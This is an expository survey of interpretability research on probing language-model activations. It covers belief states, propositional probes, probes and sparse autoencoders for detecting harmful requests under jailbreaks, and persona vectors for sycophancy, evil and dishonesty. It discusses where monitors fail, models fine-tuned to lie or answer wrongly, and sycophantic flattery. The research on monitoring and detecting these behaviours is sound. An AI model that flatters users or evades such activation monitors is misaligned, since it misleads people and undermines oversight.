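A price-tagging prompt gives both bounds exactly, so each variable has one correct value. Most text leaves more uncertain. After the first page of a novel, a reader might think it 70% likely that the narrator is a child, and revise that estimate with every sentence. A language model that predicts text well should need something similar. Researchers have looked for it both as a probability distribution over the possible states of something hidden and as a set of propositions about the situation a text describes, such as "Greg is a nurse".

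### Updating a probability

The mathematics is simplest for a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits tokens that depend on them. An observer sees only the tokens. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. If the row η lists the observer's current probabilities for the states, Bayes' rule changes it after token x to

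η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a writer is either calm or angry, and ends 10% of calm sentences and 60% of angry ones with an exclamation mark, and the rest with a full stop. After each sentence, the mood stays the same with probability 0.9. The matrix for an exclamation mark has the rows (0.09, 0.01) for calm and (0.06, 0.54) for angry. If the observer starts at (0.5, 0.5), ηT⁽ˣ⁾ is (0.075, 0.275). Dividing by the total, 0.35, gives 21% for calm and 79% for angry. If the next sentence ends with a full stop, the probability of anger falls to 60%.

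With two states, a belief is a point on a line segment whose ends represent certainty about each state, and with three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners do the same. Such a shape is called a simplex, for any number of states. Each token moves the point by a fixed rule, so the points an observer can reach form a definite pattern, which is a fractal for some processes.

### Recovering the pattern from activations

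Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this pattern in small transformers trained only to predict the next token. One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. For every input sequence, they computed the correct belief b and fitted a linear regression

b ≈ Wa + c

from the activation a, which had 64 entries. The fitted points reproduced the fractal. W and c are the same for all inputs, so the map can rotate, stretch and flatten the cloud of activations but can't place points one by one. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest.

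In Mess3, similar beliefs lead to similar next-token probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce nearly the same picture. The researchers therefore used another process, in which some of the 36 possible beliefs give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The match to beliefs appeared only when the regression used activations from all layers together. The researchers didn't test whether the network computes its beliefs with anything like the update rule.

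Text depends on many hidden factors at once. A joint distribution over five factors with three states each has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate distributions need only 5 × 2 = 10. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on data with five such factors and found that the activations came to occupy about ten dimensions, with a separate subspace for each factor, perpendicular to the others. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026), however, reports overlapping subspaces in pretrained models for variables that change independently in the text, so a reading of one variable could partly reflect another.

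### Looking for beliefs in ordinary text

Nobody can write down the hidden states of English, so there is usually no correct belief to compare with the activations. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, solved this by adding a hidden variable to the text. Jerpelea generated ordinary documents with Gemma-2-2B, steering it at each token along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea could therefore compute the correct probabilities at every token, and trained a small transformer from scratch on the documents.

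A regression on this transformer's activations recovered the probabilities with an R² of 0.49. It picked the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full access to Gemma. Most of this performance doesn't require knowledge of the ring, because a long enough stretch of text identifies the direction by itself. A regression on another transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The difference of 0.08 is better evidence than the 0.49 that the first transformer uses the previous state to infer the next one. This difference disappeared on text before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

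The average activations for the eight directions also lay partly on a ring. This ring is separate from the belief, which is a point that moves between the states as evidence comes in. The ring explained 38% of the variation among the averages, and the true order of the states fitted better than any of the 2,519 other orders. The way a hidden variable changes over time may therefore be one reason models place concepts such as weekdays on a circle.

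Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for simplices in Gemma-2-9B without knowing what the hidden states might be. The method has four steps:

1. Group the 16,384 features of an SAE by the subspaces in which their directions lie.
2. Rebuild the activations from one group at a time, and fit a simplex around them with a small network.
3. Describe each activation by its barycentric coordinates, which are the weights that make it an average of the corners. A point halfway between the first two corners of a triangle has the coordinates (0.5, 0.5, 0).
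4. Check whether these coordinates predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the group does.

On artificial data with five hidden processes, the method recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma, 13 groups looked enough like a simplex to test further. Five of them passed the prediction test, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. But with only three controls, this could be chance. If five of the 16 groups had passed for reasons unrelated to whether they were real, all three random ones would still have failed 29% of the time. The test also compares two or three free coordinates with a single feature, so a weekday circle could pass because no single feature identifies the day. Passing therefore doesn't show that the coordinates are probabilities.

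Levinson also steered activations towards particular corners and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched the corner's description. The best group, which seemed to represent grammatical person, scored 0.42, but the random groups scored 0.15 to 0.36. The same group had failed the prediction test in the interior of its triangle, where uncertain beliefs would lie. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and wants datasets in which the correct position in the simplex is known.

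### Estimating a mean and a spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) chose a task that has a known answer and that a pretrained model can already do. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution and read its probabilities for the next number. The model has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, so these probabilities show its whole predicted distribution. After about 100 numbers, the predicted distribution closely matched the true one.

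Activations for lists with means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, lay along a smooth curve. Those for lists with a mean of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200 lay along another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the predicted mean soon followed. The predicted spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to the right value.

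These curves represent estimates and give little information about the model's uncertainty in them. After seeing 500 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer can estimate the mean to within about 100/√500, or 4.5, but the next number is still uncertain by 100. A position on the curve for the mean corresponds only to the larger uncertainty, which is about the next number.

To move the estimate from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues first added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The predicted mean moved as intended, but the distribution became much too wide. When they moved the activation along a smooth curve through the average activations instead, the mean changed and the spread stayed close to 100. Another method, which combined the directions of probes for neighbouring means, kept the spread stable only between 300 and 500. The comparison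 of straight and curved paths used activations from the last layer, so it shows how the model turns an estimate into output probabilities, but little about how earlier layers form or use that estimate.

An independent reproduction found the same curves, the same slow recovery of the spread and the same advantage for the curved path. Sarfati and colleagues had also reported that interpolating between the probes for two means gives nearly the right probe for a mean in between, but the reproduction found a much weaker match, even with the original code. They had reported that the probes span fewer dimensions at the last layer than just before it, but this drop disappeared with a different optimisation algorithm.

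Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, applied similar ideas to short stories. After each sentence, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. Probes given only activations from the story itself predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each rating was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the model's probabilities, so a middling value could reflect either a mildly sad story or uncertainty about whether the story was happy or sad.

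Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Some of this is reasonable, since a sadder story is usually less happy. The distances between emotions in the model's ratings partly predicted these side effects (correlation 0.65). Steering along a probe's direction at one layer did little because later layers corrected the change, so the researchers had to steer seven layers at once. Steering with a difference of means worked at a single layer.

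### Propositional probes

A single distribution is a clumsy way to represent "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist", because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) probed for individual propositions, such as whether a certain beaker held a certain amount of a coloured liquid. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead built propositions from parts. They used Tulu-2-13B, a model based on Llama 2, and short texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

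Their method starts with one probe for names and one for each kind of attribute. The direction for "nurse", for example, is the average activation for nurses minus the average over all occupations. At each token, the occupation probe outputs the occupation whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or none if all the dot products are below a threshold.

This produces a list of names and attributes, but the list would be the same if Laura were the nurse. Earlier work had found that the activation at a name or attribute is roughly the sum of a part for the word itself and a binding vector that links the word to its partner. Feng and colleagues found a subspace in which the binding vectors of partners are similar, then paired each attribute with the name most similar to it there. Suppose this subspace has two dimensions of equal weight, with Greg at (2, 1), Laura at (−1,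 2) and "nurse" at (1.5, 1). The similarity is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4 between Greg and "nurse", and −1 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 0.5 between Laura and "nurse", so the method returns "Greg is a nurse".

To find the subspace, they removed the difference between the binding vectors of two people, which reduced the model to chance at matching attributes to people. They then added a small change x to one name's activation and y to its attribute's, with opposite changes for the other person. If F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answer, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²F/∂x∂y shows which pairs of changes restore the link. The subspace needed only 50 of the 5,120 directions.

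Swapping these 50 dimensions between two names swapped the two people's attributes in the model's answers. This worked in texts about three people, even though the researchers had found the subspace using texts about only two. A subspace from distributed alignment search, also fitted to texts about two people, failed to swap the second person's attributes with the third's.

The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. The score is the Jaccard index, the number of propositions in both the answer and the truth divided by the number in either. An answer with five of the six true propositions and one false one scores 5/7, or 0.71. Perfect detection with random pairing would get about three of the six right and score 0.33.

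| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, with the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, with the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

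The researchers fitted the probes only to simple English sentences, so the stories and Spanish text test whether they work on a different distribution. The probes recovered all six propositions for only 55% of the English stories and 26% of the Spanish ones. For the model trained to give wrong answers, the share fell to 9%.

Feng and colleagues also tested for gender bias using texts that state the genders of two people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the model's answers and the binding similarities were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, but the similarities were less biased than the answers. Some of the bias apparently affected how the model linked people to genders, before it answered any question.

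### More relations, and facts that change

With three people, the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third, although the swaps worked. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies longer texts in which each person has several attributes of the same kind, such as a city of birth and a city of residence. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, it reports a grid within a subspace of two to five dimensions. One axis follows the order in which the text introduces the people, and the other follows the order of the relations. Shifting activations by one cell raised the score of the answer that belonged to the new cell. Disturbing activations within this subspace lowered accuracy, while disturbing them within a random subspace had little effect.

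A grid based on order may capture only part of how models find the right partner. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how position becomes less reliable as a text introduces more groups, and proposes two other mechanisms, which a probe for position alone would miss. One uses the word in the question to find its group, and the other uses a pointer to the answer itself.

Facts that change over the course of a text are even harder to read. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects move in and out of numbered boxes. Probes on the last token of Llama 3.1 70B could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes. The model might compute a box's contents only when a question requires it. If so, a monitor would have no complete set of propositions to read beforehand.

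### Does the model act on what the probes read?

The swaps between names are the best evidence that a model uses these representations, because they changed its answers in the predicted way. The evidence from wrong answers is less direct, because propositional probes read the model's activations on the passage, before it reaches a question. Their success suggests that the model encoded the passage correctly, but doesn't show what happened to that information afterwards.

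*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) examined this problem in Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. The model read six pairs of items, then some distracting tokens, and had to complete one pair. At the end of training, it got 272 of 400 trials wrong, and a probe identified the right item in 225 of those.

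A probe can be correct on all of a model's errors even when no information was lost before the final choice, as an example from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows. Suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always chooses A, but the right answer can be read perfectly from its scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared a classifier fitted to the last activation with one fitted to the model's scores, and found no advantage for the activation on the final model's errors. This is a weak test, because both classifiers were close to chance on those trials.

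Steering the model from its own answer towards the probe's answer raised accuracy over all trials from 32% to 75%. Earlier in training, at step 8,000, the same procedure slightly lowered accuracy. The final model's later layers can evidently respond to the probe's direction, but Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the model may not use that direction without steering.

The link to behaviour is weaker for probabilities. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tested models that infer a user's preferences in order to choose flights. Probes recovered the probabilities before and after an update, but the distance between these probabilities and the correct ones did not predict how far the model's choices were from the correct choices. The paper concludes that the probes can't show whether the decoded belief affects the model's predictions.

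Even a representation that the model uses to answer questions may not be a belief in the everyday sense. Someone who has read *Hamlet* can answer questions about the prince without believing that he existed. The propositional probes worked on short stories as well as on plain statements, so they can measure what a text describes, but not whether the model accepts the description as true. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that tracking the truth can help a system achieve other goals, and that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. To test for acceptance, researchers would need texts that state the same propositions but give different reasons to believe them, such as a news report and a novel, and a later task in which the model should rely on only one of the texts.

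## Harmful intent: labelled probes compared with dictionary features

People can usually agree on whether a user is asking for help with something harmful, whereas it is hard to establish whether a model accepts a statement as true. Companies have a practical reason to detect harmful requests from activations, because a linear probe adds very little computation when the model runs. Labelled examples are also easy to collect, so researchers can give the same task to a dense probe, which uses every entry of the activation, and a sparse probe, which uses only a few dictionary features.

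### A test with new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published such a comparison. They thought sparse probes might do better than dense ones under distribution shift, though they did not expect this on familiar data. A dense probe has thousands of weights and can pick up many accidental patterns, while a few features that match the right concepts should not respond to them.

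The researchers read activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are text meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also placed harmful text inside harmless requests, such as a request to count its words.

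| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources of requests | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only look toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and a string of adversarial text | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Harmless requests about harmful text | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |

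The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on shifted data. The best single feature could not fit the training set. Sparse probes with about 20 features fit the training set and did well on new examples from the familiar data, but they did clearly worse than the dense probe on shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The SAEs may have performed worse than the dense probe because Google had trained them on general text formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the mixture made no significant difference.

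Even an AUROC of 0.999 may not be enough for a monitor. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and all harmful requests get the same score. An AUROC of 0.999 then means that 0.1% of harmless requests score higher. A threshold that catches all 100 harmful requests in a million would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

### Little data, bad labels and other languages

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether the same pattern holds for other concepts. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and measured its AUROC on test data. They did this first with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, and then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced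 data, an SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

They then tried four conditions in which a small set of meaningful features might help more:

- very little training data, down to two examples
- unbalanced classes, with 5% to 95% positive examples
- wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped
- distribution shift, on eight of the tasks

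SAE probes had no advantage on average in any of these settings. With wrong labels or distribution shift, the validation data was unreliable for choosing a method, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this. Removing features that looked irrelevant improved the probe on this task by only 0.024, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

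An earlier Anthropic study found that SAE probes had a slight advantage when they used each feature's maximum over all tokens in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes combine information from several tokens too.

### Why a few features may not be enough

A concept may be present in many features but only weakly in each. Suppose harmful requests raise each of 100 independent, normally distributed features by 0.3 standard deviations. A probe that adds up k of them has an AUROC of

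Φ(0.3√k / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.58 for one feature, 0.68 for five, 0.83 for 20 and 0.98 for all 100. Dilution, which occurs with years and temperatures, could have this effect. But it can't be the whole explanation for harmful intent, because 20 features were enough on familiar data.

An SAE also loses information. Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on shifted data, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. Squared error only slightly penalises an SAE for dropping a direction along which activations vary little, even if that direction is useful. With an FVE of 0.85, an SAE could leave out 150 directions that each hold 0.1% of the variance. The familiar data probably contained enough other cues to make up for the missing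 information.

Finally, the dictionary's features may not match the labellers' categories. Harmful intent covers requests as different as fraud and bomb-making. If each has its own features, a sparse probe trained on fraud will miss requests about bomb-making, while a dense probe can use whatever the two have in common. Smith and colleagues think that even a perfect SAE might have no small set of features for harmful intent, since the category depends partly on the labellers' values. But they note that this would make it surprising that the dense probe worked so well on other datasets. They guess that several of these explanations are true at once.

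### Punctuation and wrong labels

A dense probe can also outperform SAE features by relying on spurious differences in the data. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The dense probe therefore benefited from data that the SAE had helped to clean, and without that cleaning it might have done worse on shifted data.

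The shifted data could still contain cues other than harmful intent. HarmBench and AdvBench are both collections of harmful requests assembled for testing models, so they may share a style that would also help a probe on the shifted data. The harmless requests about harmful text at least make it hard for a probe to succeed by detecting dangerous words.

Dense probes can also learn labelling errors. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that often disagreed with the labels. The sentences on which they disagreed were labelled grammatical, but most were ungrammatical. Judging by the majority vote of three language models, about 25% of the dataset's labels were wrong. The single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences and about equally accurate on the whole dataset.

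### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detection and steering. Its 500 concepts came from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope features, and a language model wrote texts with and without each concept. Some of the negative examples used a related word in a different sense. Each concept had 144 training examples.

For steering, another language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that fails completely on one of them scores 0. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The researchers' own method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

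| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

SAEs score low on detection mostly because of their feature descriptions. Using the training labels to choose a feature raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the difference of means. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions often focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts. The task may also be too easy to be a good test of detecting abstract concepts, since a classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the best methods.

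The linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than SAE features at steering. To see how this can happen, suppose the first entry of an activation is the concept plus noise, and the second entry is the same noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering along it changes the second entry as much as the first, although the second does not depend on the concept. The difference of means is (1, 0), so steering along it changes only the first entry.

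### Choosing features that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to tokens in the input, while others mainly promote tokens in the output, and few do both strongly. To find the second kind, the researchers list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. They then amplify the feature while the model processes "In my experience," and check whether one of those tokens becomes likely. This takes one run of the model per feature and needs no labels.

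On Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features that did well on this check gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs in AxBench. These scores are close to the 0.602 and 0.580 that AxBench reports for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but only about half those for prompting. Better selection explains only part of the improvement, because Arad and colleagues already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it. Filtering also removes concepts whose features steer badly, so the average apparently covers an easier set than AxBench's 500 concepts, and there may be no suitable feature left for a particular concept that someone needs.

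*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead matched features to the tags that users give their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites, the best matches steered about as well as LoRA, though less well than prompting. The check on output tokens made only a modest difference here, so most of the improvement apparently came from better descriptions. But this method needs labelled data, and not needing labels is one of the main attractions of SAEs.

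Better steering with SAEs doesn't show that they are good detectors of harmful requests. A feature that promotes certain words in the output may fire on quite different words in the input, so its success at steering is weak evidence about what it detects.

### Discovering unknown concepts

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), later a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Detection and steering both start with a concept the researcher has already chosen, and many good methods exist for such tasks. An SAE can list other concepts that might be relevant, which a probe for harmful intent can't do.

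Their examples of success all start with a question about which concepts matter. One study used an SAE to find what makes readers engage with news headlines, and another traced the concepts a language model uses when it adds numbers. They suggest using SAEs in the same way to find unknown biases in models or unknown predictors of health outcomes. The question-mark feature in the DeepMind study fits this argument, since Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

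Researchers can sometimes make the same discoveries with other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop, while human ones tended to end with a space. They then ran an ordinary probe for AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens of general text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. However, an SAE can separate cues that a probe combines into one direction.

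*Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a commentary by one of AxBench's creators, questions whether SAEs discover concepts for free. A dictionary has a fixed size, and nobody has shown that it reliably finds the most common or best-represented concepts in a model. The commentary estimates that retraining the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost more than $200,000, and argues that training thousands of small supervised models would often be cheaper.

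### SAEs with random parts

A list of discovered concepts is also less useful if a partly random dictionary would produce one that looks as good. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest. The table shows results for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. The editing score measures whether swapping features changes one fact about a city without changing others.

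| Version | FVE | Probe accuracy, one feature | Probe accuracy, five features | Editing score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions predicted when features would fire about as well when the feature directions were near their random starting points (0.88) as when the SAE was fully trained (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They call this a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

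The random versions match the trained SAE less closely than the paper's summary suggests, because the summary uses different random versions for different measures. No single random version in the table comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. Across all the layers and models tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

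The version that stays near its starting points can also move considerably closer to a concept's direction. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with the concept's direction, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Stricter limits lowered the editing score only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68 at a minimum cosine of 0.95, but even that limit allows a cosine of 0.31 with the concept. For detection, the random encoder is the more relevant control, since the encoder determines when a feature fires. Its accuracy of 0.64 is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, presumably because some of the 73,728 random features happen to correlate with any given concept.

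The researchers' experiment on artificial data challenges SAEs as discovery tools more directly. They built activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE reached an FVE of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, a Top-K SAE, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were common. If the same is true of language models, SAEs are least likely to discover rare concepts, and many dangerous requests are rare in ordinary text.

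### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

After the harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority. They considered their own result too weak to justify the change by itself, but negative results on steering and other probing tasks also influenced the decision. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring data and unexplained model behaviour, but no longer thought SAEs would transform interpretability.

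In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change in the team's research, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, concrete tasks whose results show whether the research is getting closer to its real goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and developing new ones only when these fail.

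*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives SAEs as one of the main reasons for the change. The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, but the paper says it was unclear what a lower error meant for the usefulness of SAEs. The team learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent, where its prediction could turn out to be wrong. The paper also points out that incomplete understanding of models has already been useful in practice, while a nearly complete account of a network still seems far off.

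One commenter on the post objected that researchers can rarely predict the value of a scientific breakthrough, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work in this way. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The team allows for curiosity-driven research, but recommends setting a time limit and then testing any insight on a proxy task. It does not rule out that the more ambitious approach could succeed with more time and investment.

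## Character traits: measuring over a whole response

Sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong, is hard to detect from a single token. The word "yes" is sycophantic if it agrees with a false claim, but not if the claim is true. A dictionary feature for praise may fire on a congratulations card that the user asked for. A later token can hold a summary of earlier ones, because attention carries information forward, but researchers don't usually know in advance which token to read, so they can average over the whole response instead.

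Averaging also reduces noise. Suppose sycophancy raises the projection onto some direction by 0.5 at every token, while everything else makes the projection vary between tokens with a standard deviation of 2. A single token then separates sycophantic from normal responses with an AUROC of only 0.57. Averaging 100 tokens lowers the standard deviation to 0.2 and raises the AUROC to 0.96, if the noise at different tokens is independent. Averaging won't remove the effect of a response's topic, which often lasts as long as the sycophancy does.

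### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues built an automatic procedure on this idea in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, applied it to evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. From the description, generate five pairs of opposing instructions and 20 questions. For sycophancy, one instruction asks the model to be "excessively agreeable" and its opposite asks it to be "honest and direct".
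2. Have the model answer the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Discard answers that don't fit their instruction, with 50 as the dividing line.
4. Average the activations over all tokens of each answer, then over each group of answers. The persona vector v is the difference of means between the two groups.
5. To measure a new response, average its activations to get h̄ and compute the projection v·h̄/‖v‖.

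The projection has no natural zero, so it is most useful for comparisons, such as between a model before and after fine-tuning.

The procedure fails if the model won't produce the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tried 53 traits on two models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write evil answers, which left nothing to subtract from, though a vector from a fine-tuned variant did work. Both models already showed some traits strongly, such as resourcefulness, so steering hardly raised the scores for those traits and gave little evidence about what their vectors measure.

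### Predicting the effects of fine-tuning

Persona vectors can help identify, before fine-tuning, training data that may make a model behave badly. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), data that pushed activations further along the evil vector led to more evil behaviour after fine-tuning. Data written in an evil character had a larger effect than data containing bad advice.

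*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight persona vectors to models fine-tuned on false statements in four domains. On neutral questions, the models moved furthest along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and they moved further the more wrong the training data was. The same three readings also rose when the original model processed the training data. A developer could therefore check a dataset before training on it, although a high reading may partly reflect how false the data is rather than how it will change the model's character.

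Measuring several trait vectors may also provide less information than their names suggest. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked models along seven trait vectors and found that one axis explained about 80% of the drift. That axis remained dominant after correcting for overlap between the vectors. If a model's behavior gets worse in general, readings for dishonesty and evil may both rise without showing which trait has changed.

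*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports a similar problem with steering. Adding a persona vector during fine-tuning can keep a model from learning the corresponding trait, but the evil vector protected against sycophancy as well as evil. The sycophancy vector protected only against sycophancy.

### Several kinds of sycophancy

The instructions for sycophancy combine flattery and agreement. If these have perpendicular directions of equal length, the persona vector is their sum. A response that flatters the user but corrects the user's mistake then gets the same score as one that accepts the mistake without praise.

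Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate directions of this kind. They used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the model had been shown to answer correctly, to distinguish sycophantic agreement from ignorance. They varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the response contained praise, then computed a difference of means for each behaviour.

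In early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones were almost the same (cosine about 0.99). By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, and the directions separated the behaviours with an AUROC above 0.97. Praise had its own direction throughout. Steering along one direction mainly changed the corresponding behaviour, and the pattern held in other models.

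Vennemeyer and colleagues read the activation only at the token that ends the sentence. One position can therefore be enough if researchers have labels and choose the position well. Based on this result, researchers can also improve a persona vector by building separate vectors for praise and agreement and checking each against responses where only one is present.

### SAEs trained on averages

A persona vector still requires someone to choose the trait. Der and colleagues, working with Anthropic, instead trained an SAE on the average activation of each turn (one message from the user or the assistant). It learned 32,768 features from about 1.6 million turns and used about 128 of them per turn, roughly as many as an ordinary SAE of the same size uses for every token.

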